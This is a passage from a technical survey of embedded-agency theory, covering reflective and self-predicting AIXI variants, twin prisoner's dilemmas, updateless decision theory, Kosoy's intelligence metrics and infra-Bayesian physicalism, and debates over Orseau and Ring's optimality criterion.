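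Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein showed in 2016 that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning that an ordinary program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, though nobody can tell when it has settled. Wyeth and Hutter note that reflective AIXI is therefore easier to approximate than AIXI, based on what has been proved so far. They consider it an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach to embeddedness, but seriously limited because it still assumes unlimited computation. This assumption leaves it unclear how the agent would treat opportunities to improve itself.

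### Planning one step and predicting the rest

Reflective AIXI can think about other agents like itself, but it still plans its own future actions and assumes that it will carry them out. Self-AIXI, which dates from 2023, drops this assumption. It has one mixture over environments, ξ, and a separate mixture over policies, ζ, which it uses to predict its own behaviour. At each step it chooses

a = arg max Q(h, a), where Q(h, a) is the expected discounted reward if it takes a now and ζ governs what it does afterwards

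Self-AIXI maximizes only over its present action. As its history fills with well-chosen actions, ζ assigns higher probability to such actions, and the value of each present action increasingly reflects a future in which the agent keeps choosing well. Self-AIXI was meant as a model of how game-playing programs such as MuZero improve by learning to predict the moves that a search would recommend.

This works only if Self-AIXI's own policy is among the policies in ζ, and the original work gave no example of a class that contains it. Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor provide one in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), using programs with access to a reflective oracle. If the agent and its environment share the oracle, the result also covers environments that query it.

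Wyeth combined these ideas in July 2025. His self-reflective AIXI uses a single mixture over actions and percepts, as joint AIXI does, but builds it from programs with access to a reflective oracle. It looks only one step ahead, as Self-AIXI does.

| Agent | What its hypotheses describe | Reflective oracle | How it looks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | The environment | No | Plans all its actions |
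| Joint AIXI | Actions and percepts together | No | Plans all its actions |
| Reflective AIXI | The environment | Yes | Plans all its actions |
| Self-AIXI | The environment and, separately, its own policy | Optional | Chooses one action, predicts the rest |
| Self-reflective AIXI | Actions and percepts together | Yes | Chooses one action, predicts the rest |

Wyeth chose one-step planning because an embedded agent may not control all its future actions. AIXI kept sending the robot at the nuclear site back into the irradiated room, which was worth 0.5 on average, even though staying outside was worth 0.6. Self-reflective AIXI predicts its own actions inside the room, and after enough visits it predicts that it will misbehave half the time. It then values the room at 0.5 and stays out. The robot needs no special provision for radiation, provided that a program with the oracle could produce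 the environment, the policy and the interference.

The agent copes less well with interference at the moment of choice. Suppose something always swaps actions 1 and 2. If self-reflective AIXI wants action 1 to happen, it selects action 1, so action 2 happens. The variant of AIXI that recalculates its intended actions can learn to select action 2 instead. Wyeth considers his agent's choice reasonable, because a decision theory should identify the action an agent wants to take if it has control. This is a better defense of the theory than of a robot that uses it, because the robot still does the wrong thing.

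Wyeth also found that, with reflective oracles, it matters little whether an agent uses one joint mixture or two separate ones. Each distribution dominates the other up to a constant factor, so Self-AIXI can learn that it is part of its environment, and self-reflective AIXI can learn that it is not. The constant factor can still matter early on, or for actions that the agent hardly ever takes.

An agent that reads its own source code might become nearly certain of its next action. To evaluate the alternatives, it would then have to suppose something it considers almost impossible. The mixture gives every finite history a positive probability, so the calculation is always defined, but Wyeth leaves open how the agent would behave as some of these probabilities approach zero.

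### Sink or swim

One-step planning has a drawback, which Wyeth illustrates with an example he credits to a researcher who writes as Diffractor. An agent on one island wants to reach another. It is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could also choose to sink and drown. The best policy is to jump in and swim.

Suppose reaching the other island is worth 1, staying put 0.5 and drowning 0. AIXI would jump, since it assumes that it will make the best choice once it is in the water. An agent that predicts its own behaviour values the jump at the probability that it will swim. If it puts that probability at 0.4, it stays on the island and never finds out that it would have swum. It stays because it predicts its own behaviour, which is also why the robot avoids the radiation.

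The original proof that Self-AIXI comes to act as well as AIXI avoided this problem by assuming that the agent's predictions are reasonable even for actions it does not take. Wyeth objects that this condition is hard to interpret and nearly assumes the conclusion. In the island example, it amounts to assuming that the agent knows in advance that it will swim.

He tried to replace it with a condition on self-trust. If an agent's predictions of itself are right after every possible history, then choosing the best action now, expecting to do the same at every later step, is equivalent to planning the whole future. Wyeth's theorem was meant to show that nearly correct beliefs are enough. Wyeth claimed that for a deterministic environment and any tolerance ε, there is a small δ such that if the agent gives at least 1 − δ of its belief to the true combination of the environment and its own policy,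 its policy has a value within ε of the best.

Wyeth has since added a note that the theorem is broken, because the agent can underestimate the value of actions it never takes. In the island example, suppose the agent gives 99.9% of its belief to the hypothesis that it lives on the real island and follows its actual policy, which is to stay. A jump would refute that hypothesis, so what the agent expects after a jump depends entirely on the remaining 0.1%. If the hypotheses in that remainder mostly describe agents who jump and then sink, staying looks better. The agent therefore stays and gets 0.5 when it could have had 1, even though it correctly predicts everything that actually happens.

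Wyeth does not think the theorem is true as stated, but he suggests that it might hold with a specially chosen "cooperative" reflective oracle. His list of posts up to mid-August 2026 has no title that mentions a repair.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, have since obtained a related result by changing Self-AIXI so that at each step, with a small probability τ, it picks an action at random. They show that if this agent's beliefs have a grain of truth, it is asymptotically ε-optimal, meaning that with probability 1 the gap between its value and the best achievable value eventually stays below ε. The exploration rate limits how small ε can be. They need no assumption about untried actions, because the agent occasionally tries every action.

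They prove the same for a new agent, AIQI, which directly predicts the discounted reward that will follow each action, without a model of the environment. For a discount factor of 0.95 and a tolerance of 0.1, their theorem requires a τ of at most 0.0005, or one random choice in 2,000 steps. For tolerances below 1/4, no deterministic policy, including AIXI, can meet this standard in every environment.

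On the island, a random choice would eventually put the agent in the water, where it would almost always swim and so come to trust itself more. But if the agent faces the crossing repeatedly and drowning is permanent, an agent that makes random choices at a constant rate will almost certainly drown in the end. It would still be asymptotically optimal, because that criterion compares it with the best policy from its current situation, and no policy can do better once the agent has drowned. Kim and Lee's result therefore removes the questionable assumption from the theory of Self-AIXI, but it does not give Wyeth what he wanted, an agent that crosses safely because it has good reason to trust itself.

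### Beliefs about twins

Meulemans and colleagues put the agent and its surroundings into a single object, which they call a universe. A universe λ gives the probability of every sequence of actions and percepts, and the agent has a mixture ρ over many universes. Their definition of optimal action is the embedded best response, the policy with the highest value when the agent's own choices replace ρ's predictions of its actions:

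π* = arg max V(ρ^π), over all policies π

In ρ^π, the policy π supplies the actions, and ρ(e | h, a) supplies the percepts. For these percept probabilities to be defined after any history, ρ must give every finite history a positive probability, which the paper calls a grain of uncertainty. An agent that computes the embedded best response plans its whole future, like joint AIXI. The paper also studies agents that plan only k steps ahead and rely on self-prediction after that. Under further assumptions, these agents approach full planning, because once an agent has learned to predict its own k-step plans, planning k steps on top of those predictions is roughly equivalent to planning 2k steps, and so on.

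Treating actions as evidence matters most when the world contains similar agents. In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent plays one round against an exact copy of itself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0.

Suppose the agent considers two universes equally likely. In one, each copy cooperates with probability 0.9, and in the other, each cooperates with probability 0.1. Within each universe the two choices are independent, so neither player influences the other. If the agent cooperates, it updates its probability for the first universe from 0.5 to 0.9. Its estimate that the twin cooperates becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82, and cooperating is worth 1.64. If it defects, the estimate falls to 0.18, and defecting is worth 0.18 × 3 + 0.82 × 1, or 1.36, so the agent cooperates.

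An agent with separate beliefs about itself and its twin concludes instead that it should defect. It believes the twin will cooperate with probability 0.5 whatever the agent itself does, so cooperating has an expected value of 1 and defecting has an expected value of 2.

The paper measures the link between an agent and its surroundings by comparing the prior weight of a universe with the weight it would have if policy and environment were independent:

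S = log [ w(λ) / (w(π) · w(ν)) ]

In the example, each universe, each policy π and each environment ν has weight 1/2, so S is log 2, or one bit. When S is 0 for every universe, an embedded agent behaves exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent with the same prior.

A simplicity prior produces such links by itself. If an agent's program takes 1,000 bits to describe, a universe with two copies of it takes only a few bits more, while a universe with two unrelated programs of that length takes about 2,000. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* therefore argues that reasoning about twins follows from Ockham's razor. It also proves that linked beliefs predict at least as well as separate ones on average over the agent's own prior. This result doesn't show which prior is right for the actual world, where an agent may meet fewer agents similar to itself than it expects.

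### Equilibria among agents with beliefs

When there are several agents, each one's best policy depends on the others' policies. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's policy is a best reply to the others' actual policies. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer weakened this condition in the 1990s to define a subjective equilibrium, in which each player's policy is a best reply given its own beliefs, and nothing that happens in play contradicts those beliefs.

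Subjective equilibrium is a weaker notion than Nash equilibrium, but in repeated games where everyone sees all the actions and knows their own rewards, every subjective equilibrium plays out in the same way as some Nash equilibrium. In more general environments, a subjective equilibrium can play out differently from every Nash equilibrium. For example, an agent may believe that any departure from its present policy would end in disaster. Like the islander who is afraid of sinking, it never tests this belief, so it never sees evidence to the contrary and can keep a poor policy forever.

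Meulemans and colleagues define versions of both notions for agents that regard their own actions as evidence. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each policy is the best response to the agent's beliefs about its universe, including how similar the other agents are to it. In an embedded equilibrium, the policies are optimal given the agents' actual similarities. Two unrelated agents that each mistook the other for a twin could keep cooperating in a subjective embedded equilibrium, each seeing only what it expected. If they knew they had nothing in common, the argument for cooperating with a twin would no longer apply.

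The paper proves that embedded Bayesian agents whose beliefs have a grain of truth come arbitrarily close to a subjective embedded equilibrium in repeated games. They approach an embedded equilibrium only under additional conditions. In general environments, where agents see different parts of what happens, the paper proves only that they converge to a subjective equilibrium in which their private histories may be correlated.

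Meulemans and colleagues extend reflective oracles to whole universes to show that agents with a grain of truth exist. They also construct an alternative, the reflective universal inductor, a predictor that can consistently predict universes whose inhabitants use it.

### The agent's standard and the designer's

All these agents are optimal relative to their own beliefs. Two islanders with different priors may both act optimally given those priors, one by swimming across and the other by staying at home. Orseau and Ring's criterion ranks the two as initial programs. If anyone who jumps will swim under the designer's ρ, the first program scores 1 and the second 0.5. This criterion also depends on beliefs, but they are the designer's, and the same beliefs are used to score every candidate program.

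Meulemans and colleagues come close to this point when they discuss what the true universe is. An ordinary agent's true environment is the same whatever prior and planning method it uses, but an embedded agent's prior and planning method are part of the universe, so changing either changes the universe it is trying to learn. The designer's choice of prior therefore affects what happens next. The definition of an embedded best response takes ρ as given, so it provides no way to choose which ρ to install.

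The other difference is computation. None of these agents can run on a real computer, and a program that approximates one would be a different initial program, with its own score. Wyeth accepts this limitation deliberately. He expects a theory of agents with limited computation to be very hard to find, since a complete one would come close to identifying the best program for a given machine. He instead asks how an embedded agent with unlimited computation should act, because some problems, such as interference with an agent's code, seem to have little to do with the speed of its computer. He concedes that every agent inside a computationally limited universe is limited too, so the resulting theory may not apply to anything.

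An agent with unlimited computation does not need a calculator or a scratchpad, and it never has to decide whether a question is worth the time. These models resemble Orseau and Ring's space-embedded agent in this respect, since that agent could search for a shield design without using up time or computing resources.

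## Optimality judged by what a program's output implies wherever it is computed

In the histories of Reflective AIXI, Self-AIXI and the embedded Bayesian agents, each symbol is labeled as either the agent's own action or a percept, but a physical universe has no such labels. It may contain an agent's program once, many times or not at all, and other programs may perform the same calculation in a different form. A third line of research therefore treats the whole universe as one large computation and scores a program by the expected utility of that computation, given what the program outputs wherever it runs.

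### One program in two rooms

The idea goes back to Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a post on the discussion site LessWrong. An agent with source code S receives an input X, which contains all its memories and sensory data, and must choose an output. Dai views the universe as a program P that calls S as a subroutine. If S returns Y on input X, every part of P that calls S with that input receives Y. The agent works out how P would continue for each possible output and returns the output with the best result. Dai's approach later became known as updateless decision theory.

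Suppose the universe contains two rooms with a computer in each, and both computers run S on the same input. They play a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs from the twin example:

| Output in room 1 | Output in room 2 | Payoff in room 1 | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 2 | 4 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 3 |
| Defect | Defect | 1 | 2 |

If S is deterministic, it gives the same output in both rooms, so only the first and last rows can occur. S should therefore cooperate, whether the designer cares about room 1 alone or about the total. An agent that cared only about room 1 and treated the other room's output as fixed would defect, because defecting would always gain it 1.

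Meulemans's Bayesian agent also cooperated with its twin, but it treated its own choice as evidence of what the twin would do. Dai's agent doesn't need this evidence once it knows that both rooms compute the same function, because a single choice fixes both outputs. *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010) describes this as being "all your copies at once."

The argument still holds if room 2 runs a differently written program that always gives the same output as S. If room 2 runs an unrelated program, S should defect when only room 1's payoff counts and cooperate when the total counts. Cases in between are harder. *Anthropic Decision Theory*, which develops a theory related to Dai's, discusses "self-confirming linkings". These are beliefs about how agents' decisions are related, and they come true if the agents hold them.

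Now suppose that S can see the room number. Its two inputs differ, so all four rows are possible. Dai's original rule chooses the output for one input at a time, which leaves S to guess what it would return in the other room. In 2010 he changed the rule to choose all the outputs together. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the new rule as

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E), summed over all execution histories E

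where f is a complete mapping from inputs to outputs, and M(f, E) is the probability that the universe runs as E describes if the agent implements f. The agent finds the best f without using its input, and only then looks up the output for the input it has received. If utility is the total payoff, the best mapping cooperates in both rooms. If only room 1's payoff counts, the best mapping defects in room 1 and cooperates in room 2, for a score of 3. The copy in room 2 accepts a payoff of 0 because its utility function is about the universe and not about the room it is in.

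LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* describes the optimal agent as "the one with the best policy", as judged by its prior beliefs. Dai illustrates this with a coin toss. The agent starts with $100. If the coin lands heads, somebody asks the agent for the $100. If it lands tails, a reliable predictor pays the agent $10,000, provided the agent would have handed over the $100 after heads. A policy of paying leaves the agent with $0 after heads or $10,100 after tails, an average of $5,050, while a policy of refusing leaves it with $100. Dai's agent therefore pays even after seeing heads, when paying can no longer earn it anything.

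The agent can still learn from experience. In another of Dai's examples, an agent predicts the colours of balls drawn from an urn containing five red and five white. After one red ball, the best prediction is that the next is red with probability 4/9, as in ordinary Bayesian reasoning. The agent gets this answer by choosing the mapping with the best average score over all the orders in which the balls could be drawn.

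Orseau and Ring's criterion does not settle the two-room case, because whether placing bits in one room also changes the program in the other depends on how the designer writes ρ. Dai's agent instead works out from P which parts of the universe depend on its output.

This requires what Dai calls a "mathematical intuition subroutine", which estimates an output's consequences when the agent cannot fully calculate them. He does not say how it would work and lists it as an open problem. A second open problem is how to translate preferences about the physical world into preferences about the execution of programs.

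### Kosoy's intelligence metrics

Vanessa Kosoy, then writing on LessWrong as Squark, used Dai's idea to measure the intelligence of programs. By April 2013 she had reviewed Orseau and Ring's framework in *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories* and found it too general without constraints on ρ. In *Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT* (2014), she treated a program's score as the value of the decision to put that program into a robot.

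Her prior over universes starts from an innate model N, which is a rough guess about how the universe works. For example, N might state that the robot's computer follows certain rules, while its sensor readings can take any value. Kosoy includes N because nobody can program a machine without at least a guess of how it works. Each hypothesis H is a program that computes the successive states of the universe, and its weight is proportional to

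2^(−L(H)) · (1 − e^(−s(H)/t))

where L(H) is the length of H in bits, s(H) is the time for which H agrees with N, and t is the timescale over which the designer expects N to hold. A hypothesis that always agrees with N keeps its full simplicity weight. If it departs from N after a time t, it keeps about 63% of that weight, and if it departs after a tenth of t, it keeps about 10%.

A complete hypothesis about the universe determines which program the robot contains, so to score any other program q, the designer has to suppose something that contradicts the hypothesis. Kosoy handles this with a treatment of logical uncertainty that she credits to Benja Fallenstein. It assigns probabilities as if someone tossed a fair coin to decide whether each statement in a formal system is true, and discarded every set of results that leads to a contradiction of length D or less. If a short proof shows that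 statements A and B cannot both be true, and nothing else bears on them, three of the four combinations remain and A has probability 1/3. As D grows, the probability of every provable statement goes to 1 and that of every refutable statement goes to 0.

The score of program q is then

I(q) = Σ w(H) · E_D[u(H) | the program in H is q], summed over all hypotheses H

where w(H) is the weight after scaling so that all the weights add up to 1, and u(H) is the utility of the universe that H computes. For each H, Kosoy makes D as large as possible without allowing a refutation of the supposition that the program is q. The weights w(H) do not depend on q, so a program gets no credit merely for being common in pleasant universes.

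The two rooms show why this can work. A short proof establishes that each room gets 2 if S cooperates. A proof of what S actually outputs may be very long, because it has to follow S's whole computation. At proof depths between the two, it is possible to prove that each room gets 2 if S cooperates, but not to refute the assumption that S cooperates.

Kosoy finds no simple description of the program with the highest score. This does not surprise her, because any program in these universes takes time to run and has side effects. She also conjectures that t has a critical value below which an agent trusts its own mind too little to learn anything, and above which its existing knowledge helps it learn more.

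She replaced this metric in March 2014, partly because it depends on t and partly because an agent that discovered an early violation of N would lose its reason to trust its own mind. For instance, N might describe the agent as a brain that obeys particle physics, but the agent might find out that it is a cruder, molecule-level simulation.

The new metric uses two universes. In the ideal universe, the machine always obeys N and no falling anvil can damage it. The physical universe comes from an ordinary simplicity prior without N, and it determines the utility:

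I(q) = E[u(physical universe) | the ideal machine contains q]

Here E averages over both universes and over logical uncertainty. The two universes do not interact, but they can be logically linked, because the rule that puts q into the ideal machine may also roughly describe how engineers in the physical universe come to write their program. Supposing that the rule produces q then also implies something about the engineers' real, breakable machine.

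The utility function now has to cover every possible universe, including those with unfamiliar physics. Kosoy considers an agent that wants gliders in the Game of Life. She fixes a way of reading any universe as a grid of cells, counts gliders among the cells that obey the game's rules, and gives the other cells a utility of zero or some constant. The constant is arbitrary, but it can affect how much the agent wants its universe to follow the rules.

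Both metrics specify a prior and define what it means to suppose that a machine contains a given program, whereas Orseau and Ring leave these to ρ. But the designer has to supply N and a formal system, and the second metric also requires a utility function for every universe.

### Beliefs about which programs are running

Kosoy later developed a different approach with Alexander Appel, who writes as Diffractor and came up with the island example. Their paper *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2021) gives an agent beliefs about which computations the universe runs and defines its losses (utilities with the sign reversed) in terms of those computations.

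The approach builds on infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy describes in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) as a response to the failure of realizability. An infra-Bayesian agent has a set of probability distributions instead of the single distribution an ordinary Bayesian agent has. It has no view on which distribution is more likely, and it chooses the policy with the lowest worst-case expected loss across the set. Such a set can describe part of the world and leave the rest open, which suits an agent smaller than its world.

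A physicalist hypothesis covers both the state of the physical world and the outputs of programs. Let y be a list that gives an output for every program under consideration. Some lists contain errors, such as 7 × 9 = 42. Let α be the set of lists that are indistinguishable given a particular physical history. A program counts as running if every list in α gives the same output for it. If the lists give different outputs for 7 × 9, then nobody in that history has entered 7 × 9 into a working calculator or arranged 63 objects in a 7-by-9 grid.

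A "bridge transform" turns beliefs about physics and programs' outputs into beliefs about which programs are running. Suppose a program can output 0 or 1, and a lamp is lit with probability 0.9 if the output is 0 and 0.2 if it is 1. The two distributions overlap by 0.2 for a lit lamp and 0.1 for a dark one, and the total, 0.3, is the highest probability the transform allows for the program not running.

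The calculation requires uncertainty about the output, because an agent certain that 2 + 2 is 4 would always conclude that the universe is running that sum. With ordinary Bayesian beliefs, the transform implies that nearly every program is always running, so Kosoy and Appel need sets of distributions instead of a single one.

Their criterion gives each policy π the loss

L(π) = max E[ℓ(y, α)], over all distributions in B that are consistent with π

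where ℓ is the agent's loss function and B is the set of distributions that the bridge transform produces from the agent's prior. The probabilities in these distributions may add up to less than 1. The best policy has the lowest L(π). To score a program G, Kosoy and Appel draw policies at random from a baseline distribution and take the negative logarithm of the probability that one has a loss no higher than G's. With logarithms to base 2, a program that one random policy in 1,024 can match or beat scores 10.

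In Dai's theory, being consistent with π would mean that G follows π on every input. Kosoy and Appel require this only for real histories, in which the universe has also run G at every earlier step. Suppose somebody starts the computer in room 2 with invented memories of a week that no copy of S has lived through. Under Dai's theory, S is still responsible for that copy's output, but under Kosoy and Appel's it is not. They argue that an agent responsible for copies with false memories could not trust its memory, and so could not be guaranteed to learn.

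Because the hypotheses describe the universe without reference to the agent's sensors, they avoid a problem with AIXI. For AIXI, "the laws of physics change when every camera pixel goes black" is a fairly simple hypothesis, so throwing a towel over the camera can make AIXI unsure about physics. The same hypothesis stated in terms of physics is very complex because it has to pick out one particular camera.

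The agent also doesn't assume that it exists. If a hypothesis implies that the universe never runs G, the choice of policy makes no difference under that hypothesis, so the agent's choice depends on the other hypotheses.

The loss function has the same form whatever the laws of physics turn out to be. An agent that wants diamonds can define them by classical chemistry and count a diamond as real if the universe runs the computation that simulates it. Orseau and Ring's utility function, by contrast, must identify diamonds in whatever states ρ describes.

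However, there may not be an objective fact about which programs are running. If a hypothesis treats some mathematical fact as certain, the bridge transform counts that fact as present in every physical history, so which programs count as running depends partly on what the agent believes. Kosoy and Appel reply that the agent is part of the universe, so when it learns the fact, the universe contains it. They leave the question open.

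### The monotonicity principle

The most disputed feature of infra-Bayesian physicalism is a restriction on the loss function. In the lamp example, the probability that the program is not running can be anything from 0 to 0.3, because the program may be running somewhere unseen. A closer look could always reveal small features of the world that depend on further computations. The transform can therefore show that a program is running, but never that it is not.

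Together with the worst-case rule, this makes the agent always behave as if running more programs could never increase its loss. Kosoy and Appel call this the monotonicity principle. Kosoy gives the example of an agent that cares only about the experiences of seeing a red room and seeing a green room. The agent must judge having neither experience to be at least as bad as having only one, and having only one to be at least as bad as having both. The principle also implies that the destruction of everything is the worst possible outcome and that creating another world can never do net harm, although people can easily imagine worlds that are worse than nothing.

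A critical post, *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle*, describes an agent that can give a child an ice cream by creating a person and torturing him for a hundred years. The post assumes that torturing many exact copies of a person is less than proportionally worse than torturing one. In the simplest case, suppose the torture has a value of −100 whether one copy or many undergo it, and the ice cream has a value of 1. In the worst case, the same torture is already happening somewhere unseen, perhaps inside quarks. Refusing then gives −100 and accepting gives −99, so the agent accepts. If it could rule out the hidden copies, refusing would give 0 and accepting would give −99.

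Kosoy replied that the principle follows only if the agent's uncertainty allows anything to be running somewhere. The theory assumes this because it keeps the agent's beliefs consistent as its picture of physics becomes more detailed. She conjectures that learning requires such consistency, but nobody has shown that it does.

Kosoy and Appel had suggested several responses. People may not be perfect physicalists. An agent can never be sure that death is the end, so it need not rank death last. Or perhaps people should simply accept the principle. They also argued that an AI system bound by the principle would choose wrongly only in unusual cases, such as a choice between destruction and something worse. The critical post rejects this reassurance, and the torture example suggests why, since the agent there makes the wrong choice even though it could simply refuse.

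Another option was to keep only the possibilities in which as few programs as possible are running. Kosoy and Appel expected this to damage the agent's ability to learn. Ogren (2025) nevertheless develops a version of it in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, using mathematics by Kosoy. In the lamp example, the new transform sets the probability that the program is not running at 0.3, instead of allowing any value from 0 to 0.3. An agent can now believe that a program is not running, so its loss function may count some computations as bad.

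Under the old transform, extra information can only narrow the possibilities. The new transform lacks this useful property. Suppose that a program can output 1 or 2 and that the world has only one possible physical state. An agent that knows nothing about the output concludes that the program is not running. If the agent then learns that the output is 1, it concludes that the program is running, which it had previously ruled out.

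Ogren considers the lack of a learning theory the largest remaining gap. Nobody has proved a bound on how much worse a physicalist agent does while learning than it would if it already knew the truth. He adds that formal guarantees will need assumptions such as an uncorrupted memory, whereas Orseau and Ring's criterion can score a program whose memory the environment corrupts.

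## Does the criterion tell anyone what to build?

Orseau and Ring wanted an equation whose solution someone could run on a computer as a generally intelligent agent. Their criterion picks out a program only after a designer has supplied an environment law ρ, a utility function u and a length limit. Several researchers doubt that this helps, because they think most of the difficulty of building an agent lies in finding ρ and u, which the criterion takes as given.

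### What the designer has to supply

Soares makes the objection in a footnote. He grants that the criterion characterises the problem people face in building an embedded agent. But ρ must already describe our beliefs about the environment, so he thinks the criterion sheds little light on how an agent inside a world should learn about that world. He calls this question naturalised induction.

His model of a good problem description is Solomonoff's account of prediction. Solomonoff had to decide which environments are possible, how to score a predictor in each of them, and how much weight each environment gets. If one environment had all the weight, the best predictor would have that environment written into it and would never need to learn. Solomonoff instead admitted every computable environment and gave simple ones more weight. The best predictor is then one that can learn any of them, so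 the description of the problem led directly to an idealised solution.

A designer has to make all three choices before writing down ρ and u, and for an embedded agent they are still open. Most computable worlds don't contain a given program, so it would be strange to score the program against all of them, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of what it means for a world to contain a program. The list of possible worlds should include the real one even if present-day physics is wrong, as Newtonian physics turned out to be. It is also unclear whether an agent should get credit for building a better sensor or for making its surroundings easier to predict.

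The utility function raises a similar problem. Soares imagines a designer who wants diamond, defined as carbon atoms that are each bonded to four other carbon atoms. If ρ describes the world in terms of quantum fields, the designer has to say which patterns in the fields count as atoms, including the borderline cases. If ρ also covers physics that nobody has thought of yet, the designer has to define u so that it identifies carbon there too.

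One possible reply is that a specification need not be an algorithm. The shortest tour of a hundred cities is well defined even for someone who doesn't know how to find it. This is a fair answer to anyone who expects the criterion to come with a construction method, but not to Soares, who expects a good account of naturalised induction to be impractical and almost certainly uncomputable. He wants it to provide concepts for judging practical programs, as Solomonoff's work provided the simplicity prior.

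Hibbard wants a method. The agents in his book record their actions and observations, choose the finite model of the world that best combines prior probability with fit to that record, and use the model to make predictions. Orseau and Ring make no assumptions about what an agent observes, so their framework has no such record and no equation for computing ρ. Hibbard concludes that their framework cannot be the basis of a solution.

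Hibbard proposes an agent that also learns a model of itself. It calculates how well things went after earlier points in its history and learns to predict such values, which helps it judge whether more computing power would be useful. It could not learn this by simulating a better-equipped version of itself, because it lacks the resources to run the simulation. He can say how to compute each quantity in the design, at least approximately. But the design brings back separate actions and observations, which Orseau and Ring deliberately removed.

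Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the criterion assumes enough to be useful. One way to examine this doubt is to check whether the winning programs have anything in common.

### Any program can come first

Without restrictions on ρ and u, optimal programs need not have anything in common. Take any program p within the length limit, and let u be 1 for every history that starts with p and 0 for all others. Then p gets the highest possible value and all other programs get 0, even if p is an empty string. Requiring u to depend only on later states of the world would rule out this construction, but it would still allow a u that always equals 1, which makes every program optimal.

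The choice of ρ can also make any program rank first, even when u is a sensible goal. Suppose u measures the work done in a workshop. For any program p, there is an environment that reads the initial bits, does all the work itself if they are p, and shuts the workshop down otherwise. If ρ describes that environment, p ranks first.

Orseau and Ring argue that no agent does as well as all the others in every environment. Their argument uses the reverse case, an environment that reads an agent's code and punishes only that agent. The argument is diagonal because it constructs a counterexample for each possible agent. Guarantees that hold across a whole class of environments, like Kim and Lee's, depend on the environment reacting only to the agent's actions. Such an environment has to treat two agents the same for as long as they act the same, whereas one that reads their code can treat them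 differently from the start.

Suppose the length limit is two bits, which allows seven programs, counting the empty one. Let ρ give probability 1/7 to each of seven environments, each hostile to a different program. Every program gets 6/7 of the maximum, so all seven tie. If the designer moves a little probability from the environment hostile to program A to the one hostile to program B, A comes first and B comes last.

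The criterion by itself therefore implies nothing about good design. The same is true of expected utility theory, since any choice is best given some set of beliefs and desires. People can still use that theory because they have beliefs and desires to apply it to. The criterion's usefulness therefore depends on how good ρ has to be before its recommendations are worth following.

A simple bound gives part of the answer. Suppose ρ is a mixture of possible worlds, in which the real world has weight w. If some rival program beats the winner by d in the real world, this adds w × d to the rival's lead. The winner must make up the difference in the other worlds, where it can gain at most 1 − w, because all values lie between 0 and 1. Hence

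d ≤ (1 − w)/w

The winner's value in the real world is within about 0.001 of the best program's when w = 0.999, and within about 0.11 when w = 0.9. If w is 1/2 or less, the bound is no help, because two values can never differ by more than 1.

Wyeth's islander did much worse even with 99.9% of its belief on the truth, because it mispredicted its own swimming. A designer who ranks whole programs would not make this mistake. The designer averages each program's score over possible worlds, and in the real world the program that jumps also swims. But the bound also supports Soares, because it only helps designers who already give the real world more than half of their belief. A ρ that spreads its weight over all computable worlds gives the real world far less than that.

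### A safer workshop

The criterion can still help a designer who knows only a few relevant facts. In the earlier workshop example, an accident erased an unshielded program with probability 0.2 per step and a shielded one with probability 0.05. Suppose both probabilities are ten times smaller, 0.02 and 0.005, and everything else stays the same.

The program "work" then has a value of 0.1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.98), or about 0.847. Full output behind a shield from the start would have a value of 0.1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.995), or about 0.957. "Build, then work" starts one step late and may not survive that step, so its value is 0.9 × 0.98 × 0.957, or about 0.844.

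| Program | Accident probabilities 0.2 and 0.05 | Accident probabilities 0.02 and 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 0.357 | 0.847 |
| Always guard | 0.345 | 0.478 |
| Build, then work | 0.497 | 0.844 |
| Search, build, then work | 0.257 | 0.657 |

"Work" now narrowly beats "build, then work". The best design depends on the accident probabilities, which the criterion does not supply. That isn't a reason to reject the criterion, since a good bridge design also depends on the wind, and engineers don't reject structural mechanics because it doesn't predict how windy a site is.

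By the same calculation, if a shield always reduces the accident probability to a quarter of what it was, building one first is better than starting work at once when the unshielded probability is between about 2.1% and 59%. Below that range, the shield's protection doesn't make up for the step of work lost to building it. Above it, the program is too likely to be erased before it finishes the shield.

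A designer who doesn't know which of the two workshops she has can include both in ρ. If she thinks they are equally likely, "build, then work" averages 0.670 and "work" averages 0.602. Building the shield gains about 0.139 in the dangerous workshop and loses about 0.003 in the safe one, so she should build it unless she is more than about 97.6% sure that the workshop is safe. This advice is useful and requires only a rough idea of the risk, but the example has just two possible worlds and four programs, and somebody had to think of all of them.

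### Starting from a universal distribution

Orseau and Ring suggest that ρ might come from a universal distribution adjusted for whatever the designers know. They admit that "we greatly lack insight into ρ", meaning the universe we live in. One relevant fact they mention is that our universe allows intelligent agents to persist over long stretches of space and time, partly thanks to protective skulls. They hope their equation will help people work out what other information is needed.

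A universal distribution still leaves the designer a choice, because its weights depend on which reference computer is used to measure program length. This choice makes little difference to a pure predictor, which corrects its initial weights as data come in. But an agent's beliefs also determine which data it will see.

Researchers had conjectured that AIXI would eventually act optimally in every computable environment. Leike and Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that the choice of universal prior can prevent this. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* cites their work and earlier results by Orseau as showing that, under some universal priors, AIXI never converges to optimal behaviour. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes three bad priors.

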